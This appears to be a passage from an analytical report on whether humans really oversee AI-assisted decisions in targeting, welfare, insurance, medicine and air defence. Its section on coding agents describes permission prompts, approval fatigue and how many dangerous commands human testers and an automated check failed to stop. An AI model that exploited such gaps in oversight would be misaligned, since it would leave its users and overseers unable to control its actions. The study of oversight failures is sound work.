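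The airmen and Space Force personnel in MASH had orders to stress-test the AI's logic, with the developers sitting behind them. This is a good way to improve software but a poor measure of vigilance, because people looking for faults will find more of them than people working a normal shift. Analysts were still working on the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared. At a later DASH, researchers tracked how the crews worked and concluded that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up operators' mental capacity, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. That finding does not show whether operators would use the capacity for checking.

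The Air Force could measure how often crews reject bad options with little extra work. Somebody has already judged which options were viable, so the organisers could show a new crew a mixture of good and bad ones and count how many bad ones it approved. Subtle errors that real tools have made are better test material than invented ones. The results would also be useful outside the Air Force. For example, *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an Army aid, still in development, that would let commanders use simulation to explore courses of action during live operations.

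### Seeding errors and raising the tempo

A test for control loss can start from a map of the chain. In the invented clinic example, the map pointed to the commander, who approved a strike using a casualty estimate without seeing how old it was. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the suspected step, the expected failure and the lowest acceptable result. Here, commanders should stop at least 80 per cent of strikes that rest on an out-of-date estimate.
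2. Plant realistic errors just before that step, among a larger number of sound files.
3. Begin at a comfortable pace and shorten the time per file in stages.
4. Record whether the commander notices each error, what reason the commander gives, and whether the refusal stops the strike in time.
5. Find the pace at which the result falls below the limit.

Testers must set the minimum acceptable score before the trial, because after a disappointing result they may be tempted to decide that 60 per cent was enough. Commanders may improve with practice or tire during the day, so testers should repeat the first pace at the end and check whether the score has changed.

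Some of the planted errors should be errors of ethical judgment. One file might contain a current, accurate estimate of civilian deaths for a target of so little military value that the strike would plainly be unlawful. Military lawyers would have to agree beforehand that it was unlawful, which limits the test to clear cases. In some runs, an actor playing a superior could press for speed, to see whether commanders who have spotted an error still refuse to approve the strike.

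Suppose ten commanders take part and together face 60 planted errors at each pace. The results might look like this, with all figures invented:

| Time per file | Errors noticed | Correct reason given | Strike stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 57 | 55 | 55 |
| 5 minutes | 54 | 52 | 51 |
| 2 minutes | 48 | 45 | 30 |

At two minutes, commanders stop only 30 of the 60 strikes, far below the limit. They notice 48 of the errors and correctly explain 45, so in 15 of the 30 failures they understand the error but refuse the strike too late. A quicker way to cancel a strike would help in those cases, and a better screen might help in the other 15.

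The five-minute result is inconclusive. Commanders stopped 85 per cent of the strikes, which is above the limit, but a group whose true rate was only 80 per cent would do at least this well about one time in five. The same group would match the ten-minute result only about once in 80 tries. The tester can therefore approve ten minutes and reject two, but needs more data to decide on five.

### How many errors a tester needs

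A perfect score can also mislead. If reviewers catch all of n seeded errors, the highest miss rate p that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 30 seeded errors with no miss, p is 9.5 per cent, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten. The approximation 3/n gives 10 per cent. Lowering this upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 errors without a miss. With one miss among 30 errors, the limit rises to about 15 per cent.

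The formula assumes that each error is an independent trial, so testers need a variety of commanders and errors. If one commander catches all 30 errors, the result may not apply to other commanders. If the errors are all copies of the same stale estimate, it may not apply to other kinds of error.

Testing at realistic error rates takes a lot of time. In the clinic test, planting 180 errors at a rate of one in ten files would require 1,800 files and 170 hours of commanders' time. If the real software errs once in a hundred files, matching that rate would take ten times as long. Planting errors more often shortens the test but makes them easier to catch. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target object. The searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred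 did. A test seeded with many errors is therefore likely to overstate how well reviewers catch errors in real use, so passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, which strongly suggests a problem.

### Airport screening as a precedent

Airports have seeded errors into ordinary work for more than two decades, using a method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report the threat, the software reveals that it was fictional. It also notifies screeners who miss one. Over months, managers build a record of which kinds of threat each screener misses. The fictional images may also keep screeners alert, because real bombs are so rare that a screener could work a whole career without seeing one.

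The precedent shows that an organisation can test its staff without stopping work or warning them of each trial. But such trials measure only detection, not ethical judgment. Screeners can also learn to recognise the test images unless somebody keeps replacing them.

Missing a test image at an airport harms nobody, but a commander who fails to notice that a target is false in a live targeting system could get someone killed. An army should therefore seed errors only in exercises or on a copy of the system with no link to weapons. A welfare agency could put flagged claims from made-up claimants in its caseworkers' live queue, because no family would lose money if a caseworker approved a wrongful suspension.

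### What current rules require testers to show

The main rules on human oversight would all allow such a test, but none requires one or sets a highest acceptable miss rate.

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also stay within the commander's limits on time and area, or else break off the engagement or request the operator's input. Operators need a readily understandable interface and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive doesn't say how to measure what is "appropriate", or require testers to measure how often operators catch a wrong target. It covers weapon systems, so planning software that controls no weapon, such as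 the DASH tools, appears to fall outside it.

JSP 936, which the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2024, covers AI across defence, including decision support. It requires teams to plan the human role in each system, assess the ethical risks, and collect test evidence throughout the system's life. Teams choose their own measures of whether the human role works.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to describing the three capacities. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they remain aware of automation bias. But a provider could meet this requirement with an on-screen warning, and in Skitka's experiment an on-screen reminder to verify had no effect.

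Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because pairs who monitored a system together in Skitka's experiment did no better than people working alone.

The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that the EU agreed in 2026 delayed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as decisions on welfare benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

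Data-protection law already applies to the caseworker. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. Under European regulators' 2018 guidance, an organisation cannot avoid this rule with a "token gesture" of human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 likewise makes "meaningful human involvement" the test. Neither the EU rules nor the British Act sets a minimum time per file or a catch rate, so an agency that gives caseworkers three minutes per file could argue that its reviews are genuine, and a claimant would have little to measure them against.

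Legislators have good reason not to set a single legal limit on the share of errors that reviewers may miss. Missing one in ten might be tolerable when an agency can restore a payment the next day, but not when the error is a strike on a clinic. Legislators could instead require each organisation to set its own limit before testing, and to publish that limit with the number of errors it planted in the test and the number its reviewers stopped in time.

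## What records of systems in use reveal

An organisation that has never tested its reviewers may still have evidence about them, because its software records their ordinary work. A log can record when a reviewer opened a file and when they decided, whether they accepted the recommendation, what reason they gave, and whether anyone later corrected the decision. Unlike most people in laboratory experiments, these reviewers faced real deadlines and superiors. However, nobody knows for certain which recommendations were wrong, because the errors were not planted as they can be in a test.

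### What an override rate hides

The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that people reject or change, is easy to count but doesn't by itself show how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 has the same 2 per cent override rate as one who rejects 20 at random, but the second reviewer catches an average of only 20 × 20/1,000 = 0.4 errors.

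| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 0.4 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 19.6 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 19.6 |
| Correct recommendations accepted | 980 | 960.4 |

To tell them apart, an auditor has to check their decisions. Checking the 20 rejections is quick and would expose the random reviewer at once, but not a reviewer who rejects only two recommendations, both wrong, and lets the other 18 errors through. Finding those 18 means checking accepted recommendations, which takes much longer. About 2 per cent of the random reviewer's acceptances are errors, so an auditor who checked 50 of them would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no errors. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to check about 150. If the errors are seeded, the tester already knows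 where they are and does not have to search.

Several public bodies' override rates are known, but they are hard to interpret. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that someone will attack a partner or former partner again. Officers can raise the score, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that they accept it about 95 per cent of the time. Polish job centres used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups that qualified for different help. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The group's account of the clerks' working conditions is more informative than the rate, because it suggests that they lacked time and feared their supervisors' reaction.

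A high override rate would not prove careful review either, because a judge can depart from a risk score out of habit without reviewing it. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the judges changed their practice at first but gradually returned to their old habits.

### Seconds per case

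In 2023 ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests Cigna would pay for, and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment.

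The average doesn't show how much review time varied between claims, but it is so low that the doctors could have spent two minutes on at most one claim in a hundred, even if they spent no time on the rest.

A long review time is weaker evidence of how carefully a caseworker checked a file than a short one, because the clock keeps running while the caseworker takes a phone call with the file open. A log of which documents the caseworker opened would be better, since someone who never opened the bank statement cannot have checked it. Recorded reasons can also mislead, because a reviewer who must choose one from a menu before closing the file can click "evidence reviewed" without having reviewed it. A note such as "rang the employer, who confirmed the dates" is more convincing because it contains information the software did not supply.

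### Who gets a mistake corrected

Appeals show that some decisions were wrong, but the people who appeal are not typical. A 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another American insurer, concerns software that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions.

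On the plaintiffs' figures, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. That is 90 per cent of appeals but only 0.18 per cent of all denials, so a manager and a critic could each truthfully cite the figure that suited them. Neither figure is the error rate, because nobody re-examined the other 99,800 denials and patients with strong cases may be the most likely to appeal.

The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length the software predicted. Under a target like that, a low override rate mostly measures how closely staff follow instructions.

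### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claims about hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said that the Lavender program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as possible targets. A separate program, the Gospel, marks buildings.

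According to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., reported having "zero added value as a human" and spending about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, to confirm that the target was a man. The army assumed that a woman on the list was probably an error.

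Completing 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. But more time would have achieved little, because listening for a man's voice could catch only one kind of mistake. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. An officer using this check would approve that target however long the review lasted. If the account is right, the officers lost the capacity to review targets at the approval step because of what the army asked them to check.

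If the error rate of about 10 per cent applied to all 37,000 people, 3,700 would have been wrongly marked, but the rate came from one sample at one point in the war. B. recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets", and said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower ratings. Lowering the threshold added police officers and civil-defence workers. The error rate was probably higher among these additional targets, and the original sample could not have shown this.

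Ethical reasoning seems to have narrowed as well. Two of the officers said that the army decided in advance, without weighing each case, that a strike on a junior militant could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. Setting this limit was a kind of prior control, but it took the judgment of proportionality away from the people who knew which house they were about to hit.

Some of the officers defended the system. One argued that a full check was worth an officer's time only for senior commanders. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The concern about human judgment under stress is serious, but the report contains no comparison between Lavender's errors and those of grieving soldiers. Even if Lavender made fewer errors, nobody would have been in a position to catch those that remained.

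The account of the Gospel also rests on anonymous testimony, from seven current and former intelligence officials, as Common Dreams notes. Official statements support part of it. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and the machine produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. The military described its goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. The two would match if staff and the software were always right, but also if staff accepted every recommendation without checking it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

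Israel's military, the IDF, rejected the claims about Lavender in a reply to the Guardian. It said that it used no AI system to identify or predict who was a militant, and that the "system" was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. It denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

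Part of this disagreement may arise because the IDF describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether software rated people. +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which a commander of the military's data-science centre described a machine that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, with staff setting the threshold for attack. The lecture gives some support to the officers' description of the tool, but not to their description of the reviews, because the commander insisted that people made the final decisions.

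The six officers chose to speak, so they are not a random sample, and their anonymity makes their accounts hard to cross-check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports unless the IDF gives access to its systems. *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026), an article on the activist website Refusenik, describes a forthcoming documentary in which 24 intelligence personnel speak about automated software and pre-authorised civilian deaths. If they worked in different units from the first six, their testimony would make it harder to dismiss the practice as one team's shortcut.

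Logs would be stronger evidence than testimony if they recorded which intelligence each analyst opened and how many targets each rejected. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Whether or not this is right about Gaza, a log containing only approvals would be almost useless, because every file would carry a signature even if nobody had reviewed it. Problems may also have begun before anyone signed, since Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

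### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Other researchers have looked for the effects of AI in records of deaths. Project Maven's image-recognition software reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, Shabibi (2026) compared alleged US strikes in the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

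| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest reflect a higher toll per strike. That increase is less certain, because a few very deadly strikes could produce it.

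Maven's designers wanted more strikes, since its purpose was to find targets faster. But the rules changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so the period before Maven includes months under both the old and new rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven began would remove some of the confusion, but it would leave very few strikes to compare.

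The analysis cannot separate a loss of human control from other causes, and Shabibi acknowledges that policy changes contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the casualty figures contain nothing about what commanders saw, how long they took or what they refused. Commanders in full control could have caused the same rise by knowingly accepting more risk to civilians. The figures do weaken the claim that AI made these strikes safer, since any such benefit was too small to offset the causes of the rise.

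A 2019 strike in Syria shows what a better record would need to contain. During the raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who later said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press, a claim the US military rejected. Judging human control over the strike requires knowing what the commander knew about the people in the vehicle and whether there was time to find out more. Establishing this takes an investigation of the particular strike, such as the Pentagon's review of the attack on a school in Minab, Iran, described in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

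### Staff who resisted wrong scores

The clearest evidence that reviewers do not always defer comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff who answer a child-abuse hotline there decide which reports the county should investigate. Since 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. For a time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores without the staff knowing.

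De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff decisions changed after the tool was introduced, which shows they were using it. But staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

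The fault worked like an accidental test with seeded errors, but with real families, workload and supervisors. This makes it better evidence about daily work than most laboratory studies, and it counts against the view that people in the loop merely defer. The staff had three advantages that B. did not: they had heard the caller's account, which the score did not include, they could look up the family's history themselves, and they had a supervisor who could give approval.

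The study does not show that the staff's decisions were right. A score was "wrong" if it differed from the one the tool would have displayed without the fault, and even that score might have been inaccurate for the family. The staff also followed some wrong scores.

A later study of the same county, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), found that following the tool alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The staff's actual decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, staff described looking at the whole family situation and adjusting for information unavailable to the tool. The smaller gap is evidence of moral as well as factual judgment, and counts of caught errors cannot provide such evidence. It does not by itself mean that children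 were better protected, and the findings on accuracy were more mixed.

Such studies are rare because researchers need both the score and the decision for each case. Eiermann et al. (2026) observe in *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* that decisions that combine human expertise and machine scores have proven difficult to study. An agency that wants to learn whether its staff resist bad scores should store each score exactly as staff saw it, since software updates may make it impossible to reconstruct later.

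### Detection after clinicians grow used to AI

Reviewers who can catch a machine's mistakes today may lose that skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After AI was introduced, the 19 experienced doctors used it in some examinations but not others.

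The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before they began using AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they performed without it in the three months after. The researchers suggest that relying on AI had made the doctors less attentive or less skilled when they worked without it.

In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, which is also lower than before AI was introduced. Lost skill might have affected examinations both with and without AI. But the number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed. The study was observational, and part of the six-point fall probably has causes other than habit.

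A hospital that recorded only examinations done with AI could not detect a decline in its doctors' unaided skill until the software failed. Having doctors perform a random sample of examinations without AI would reveal the decline, but those patients would get worse examinations if the AI does help. A welfare agency could test its staff the same way, with almost no downside, by hiding the AI's fraud score on a few files a week.

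### Approvals for software agents

Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, produce enormous numbers of approval records. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

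The contrast shows that users will sometimes reject what the same software proposes. It does not show that they check plans for danger, because someone may reject a plan to get a different feature. Plans also come with an explanation, while dozens of commands can arrive when the user is busy with other work.

The 97 per cent approval rate is harder to interpret. Anthropic says that most requests are likely to be routine, and approving a routine request is correct. The figure does not show how many requests were dangerous, how many dangerous requests users approved, or how long users looked at each request. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, users could approve 97 per cent of requests whether they caught every dangerous one or none.

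It also leaves out the requests that nobody saw. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. These users had replaced real-time control with prior control, which was often very loose. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. They let the agent run without approvals in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for beginners, but they also interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent. They may have learned to supervise by watching, although harder tasks could also explain the interruptions.

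Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to learn whether people notice danger. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

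The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the automated check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people too, just as a blurred image can mislead both an analyst and an officer.

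The testers may have been less careful than real users, since they were working on somebody else's project and had nothing at stake, or more careful, because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. Its evidence from real work also favours the automated check but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so they may have been doing different kinds of work.

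In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. Claude Code now returns to manual approval only after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users will therefore see fewer but harder requests, so later approval rates will not be comparable with the 97 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so that advice will work only if people read requests far more closely when they know the stakes are high.

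## What investigations of failures found

Investigations provide the most detailed evidence about single decisions. A log records that somebody clicked "approve", but an investigator can also interview that person, reconstruct what was on the screen and establish what was true at the time. However, investigators mostly study disasters, so they seldom learn how often the same weak step did no harm.

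Investigators also know the outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each possible outcome had been. Readers who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Similarly, once a missile has hit a school, an old note about changes at the site looks like an obvious warning, although it may have been one of thousands.

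### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar and other signals into a picture of nearby ships and aircraft. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared the system's recordings with the crew's accounts. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

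The equipment collected the data correctly, but the crew misinterpreted it. A sailor attributed a military code to the airliner, probably because the equipment was still picking up signals from the airport, which military aircraft also used. After someone announced that the aircraft was an F-14, other crew members read its altitude figures as a descent. Fogarty thought that stress and expectation had led them to distort the data without realising it.

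There were several later chances to catch the mistake. A sailor checked a timetable of civilian flights but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged the remark. The captain of a nearby American frigate judged that the aircraft was no threat. Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

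Rogers could override the identification, since the ship would not fire without his permission, but he could not review it because he depended on spoken reports. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so somebody had to read the figures from a small display and compare them over time. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, endorsed the investigation and recommended adding altitude to the large screens. His recommendation implies that the display contributed, even though the official explanation emphasised the crew's stress.

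Later analysts have proposed another explanation, that the crew looked up the wrong aircraft. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to a different aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read accurate figures for that other aircraft. If that happened, a calmer crew could have made the same mistake.

The investigation also had limits because the US Navy was investigating its own ship, and Crowe did not publicly confirm until 1992 that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters. The recordings are still strong evidence that the computer's data were largely correct, so the crew might have saved the airliner by looking directly at its altitude, but not by being more sceptical of the computer.

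### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad. The aircraft's identification signal had also failed, probably without the crew knowing.

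Missing data at the collection stage let a wrong classification at the interpretation stage go unchallenged. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and believed that they were the target. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and they lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They could have declined to fire, but they had little means of checking the classification. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

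On 2 April another battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after its software mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered launchers to be made ready in case they were needed. One battery was in automatic mode, so making its launcher ready was enough to fire. If this account is right, the officer's order caused a launch that the officer had not decided on, and the chance to override it passed before anyone knew they needed it.

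A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and recommended more human oversight. It counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Even a classifier that mistook only one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

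More oversight requires operators who are capable of it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootings for the US Army, argued that people cannot watch a screen passively for hours and then exercise expert judgment within seconds. He wanted much deeper training, so that operators would know when the software was likely to fail.

### How weak control became normal

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that the history of air defence has lowered expectations of what a human operator should do. Armies automated detection first, then tracking, classification and the choice of weapon. Each step was a reasonable response to faster missiles. Together, these steps left operators with little to do until an emergency, when they face the impossible task of judging a complex system in seconds. Because armies kept using these systems and describing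 them as under human control, weak control came to look acceptable.

Scharre objected that many uncontroversial weapons would fail a strict standard of human control, and took this as a sign that the standard was too demanding. Bode and Watts instead see it as a sign that people stopped objecting to those weapons too soon.

Long use of air defence systems does not prove that human control over them is adequate. It is harder to show that air defence led governments to accept weak control elsewhere, since they may have wanted speed for other reasons. The case for automation is also unusually strong in air defence, because a ship's crew may die while an officer thinks. That argument does not apply to an army planning a strike on a fixed building days ahead.

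### Why Petrov doubted the warning

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile flames. The error therefore arose at the interpretation stage, and Petrov stopped it before anyone had to decide on a response.

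Petrov later gave several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars showed no missiles, and he knew engineers had rushed the satellite system into service. He was also an engineer who had worked on the system. Many of the other duty officers were career soldiers, and he thought they would have passed the warning on. He still put the odds that the warning was real at about even.

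Petrov therefore had independent evidence, expert knowledge of how the machine failed, and a few minutes to use them. Rogers and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less time and believed they were under attack. Petrov was also willing to accept the consequences of being wrong. His superiors later reprimanded him for an incomplete logbook, which would not have encouraged other officers to take the same risk.

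His reasoning worked partly because the error looked implausible. If the same fault had falsely reported 500 launches, his first argument would have supported treating the warning as real. His refusal may also have mattered less than popular accounts suggest, since Soviet leaders would probably have waited for radar confirmation before launching.

The response to an American false alarm in November 1979 depended less on one person's character. Computers at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, displayed a large Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training scenario. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned within minutes that none had detected a launch. An organisation can require this kind of check even though it cannot rely on having someone like Petrov on duty.

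### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 deaths and identified victims by name where it could.

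The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of the same compound. By 2017 walls divided the two, and they had separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and the school had its own website. US databases still listed the site as military. According to Just Security, several news outlets reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had traced the error to this outdated label from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

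Most public information about the later steps comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September 2026, drawing on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, and Torpey summarises it. For each step, the table shows what people have reported and, separately, how strong the evidence is. The column on missing capacities is an inference from those reports.

| Step | Reported failure | Capacity missing | Strength of the evidence |
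|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The database kept the old military label | Review | Reported preliminary US finding, supported by satellite images |
| Interpretation | In 2019 an analyst noted changes in a system not connected to the targeting database | Review | Press reports citing officials |
| Recommendation | Maven recommended the site as a first-day target, and users expected it to flag stale records | Review | Anonymous officials; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
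| Approval | Reviewers did not remove the site | Probably review, possibly reasoning | Former officials describe the usual procedure, but what these reviewers saw is not public |
| Strike | No civilian-harm specialist had looked at the site before launch | Override, since nobody who knew about the school was in a position to stop the strike | Press reports citing officials |

The chain resembles the invented clinic case, in which a date was lost between two desks. An analyst noticed that the site had changed, but the people who assembled the strike never saw the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. Giving the final approver more authority would not have corrected either one.

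#### What is official

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September that it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) adds that the mission considered the school clearly identifiable. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, that the failure "went beyond mere negligence", and that the attackers had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

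"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The mission worked from satellite images, video and dozens of interviews, and Iran did not grant it the access it requested. This evidence is enough to establish that the building looked like a school, but it is weaker on what particular officers knew. A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible, and pointed to the US withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council.

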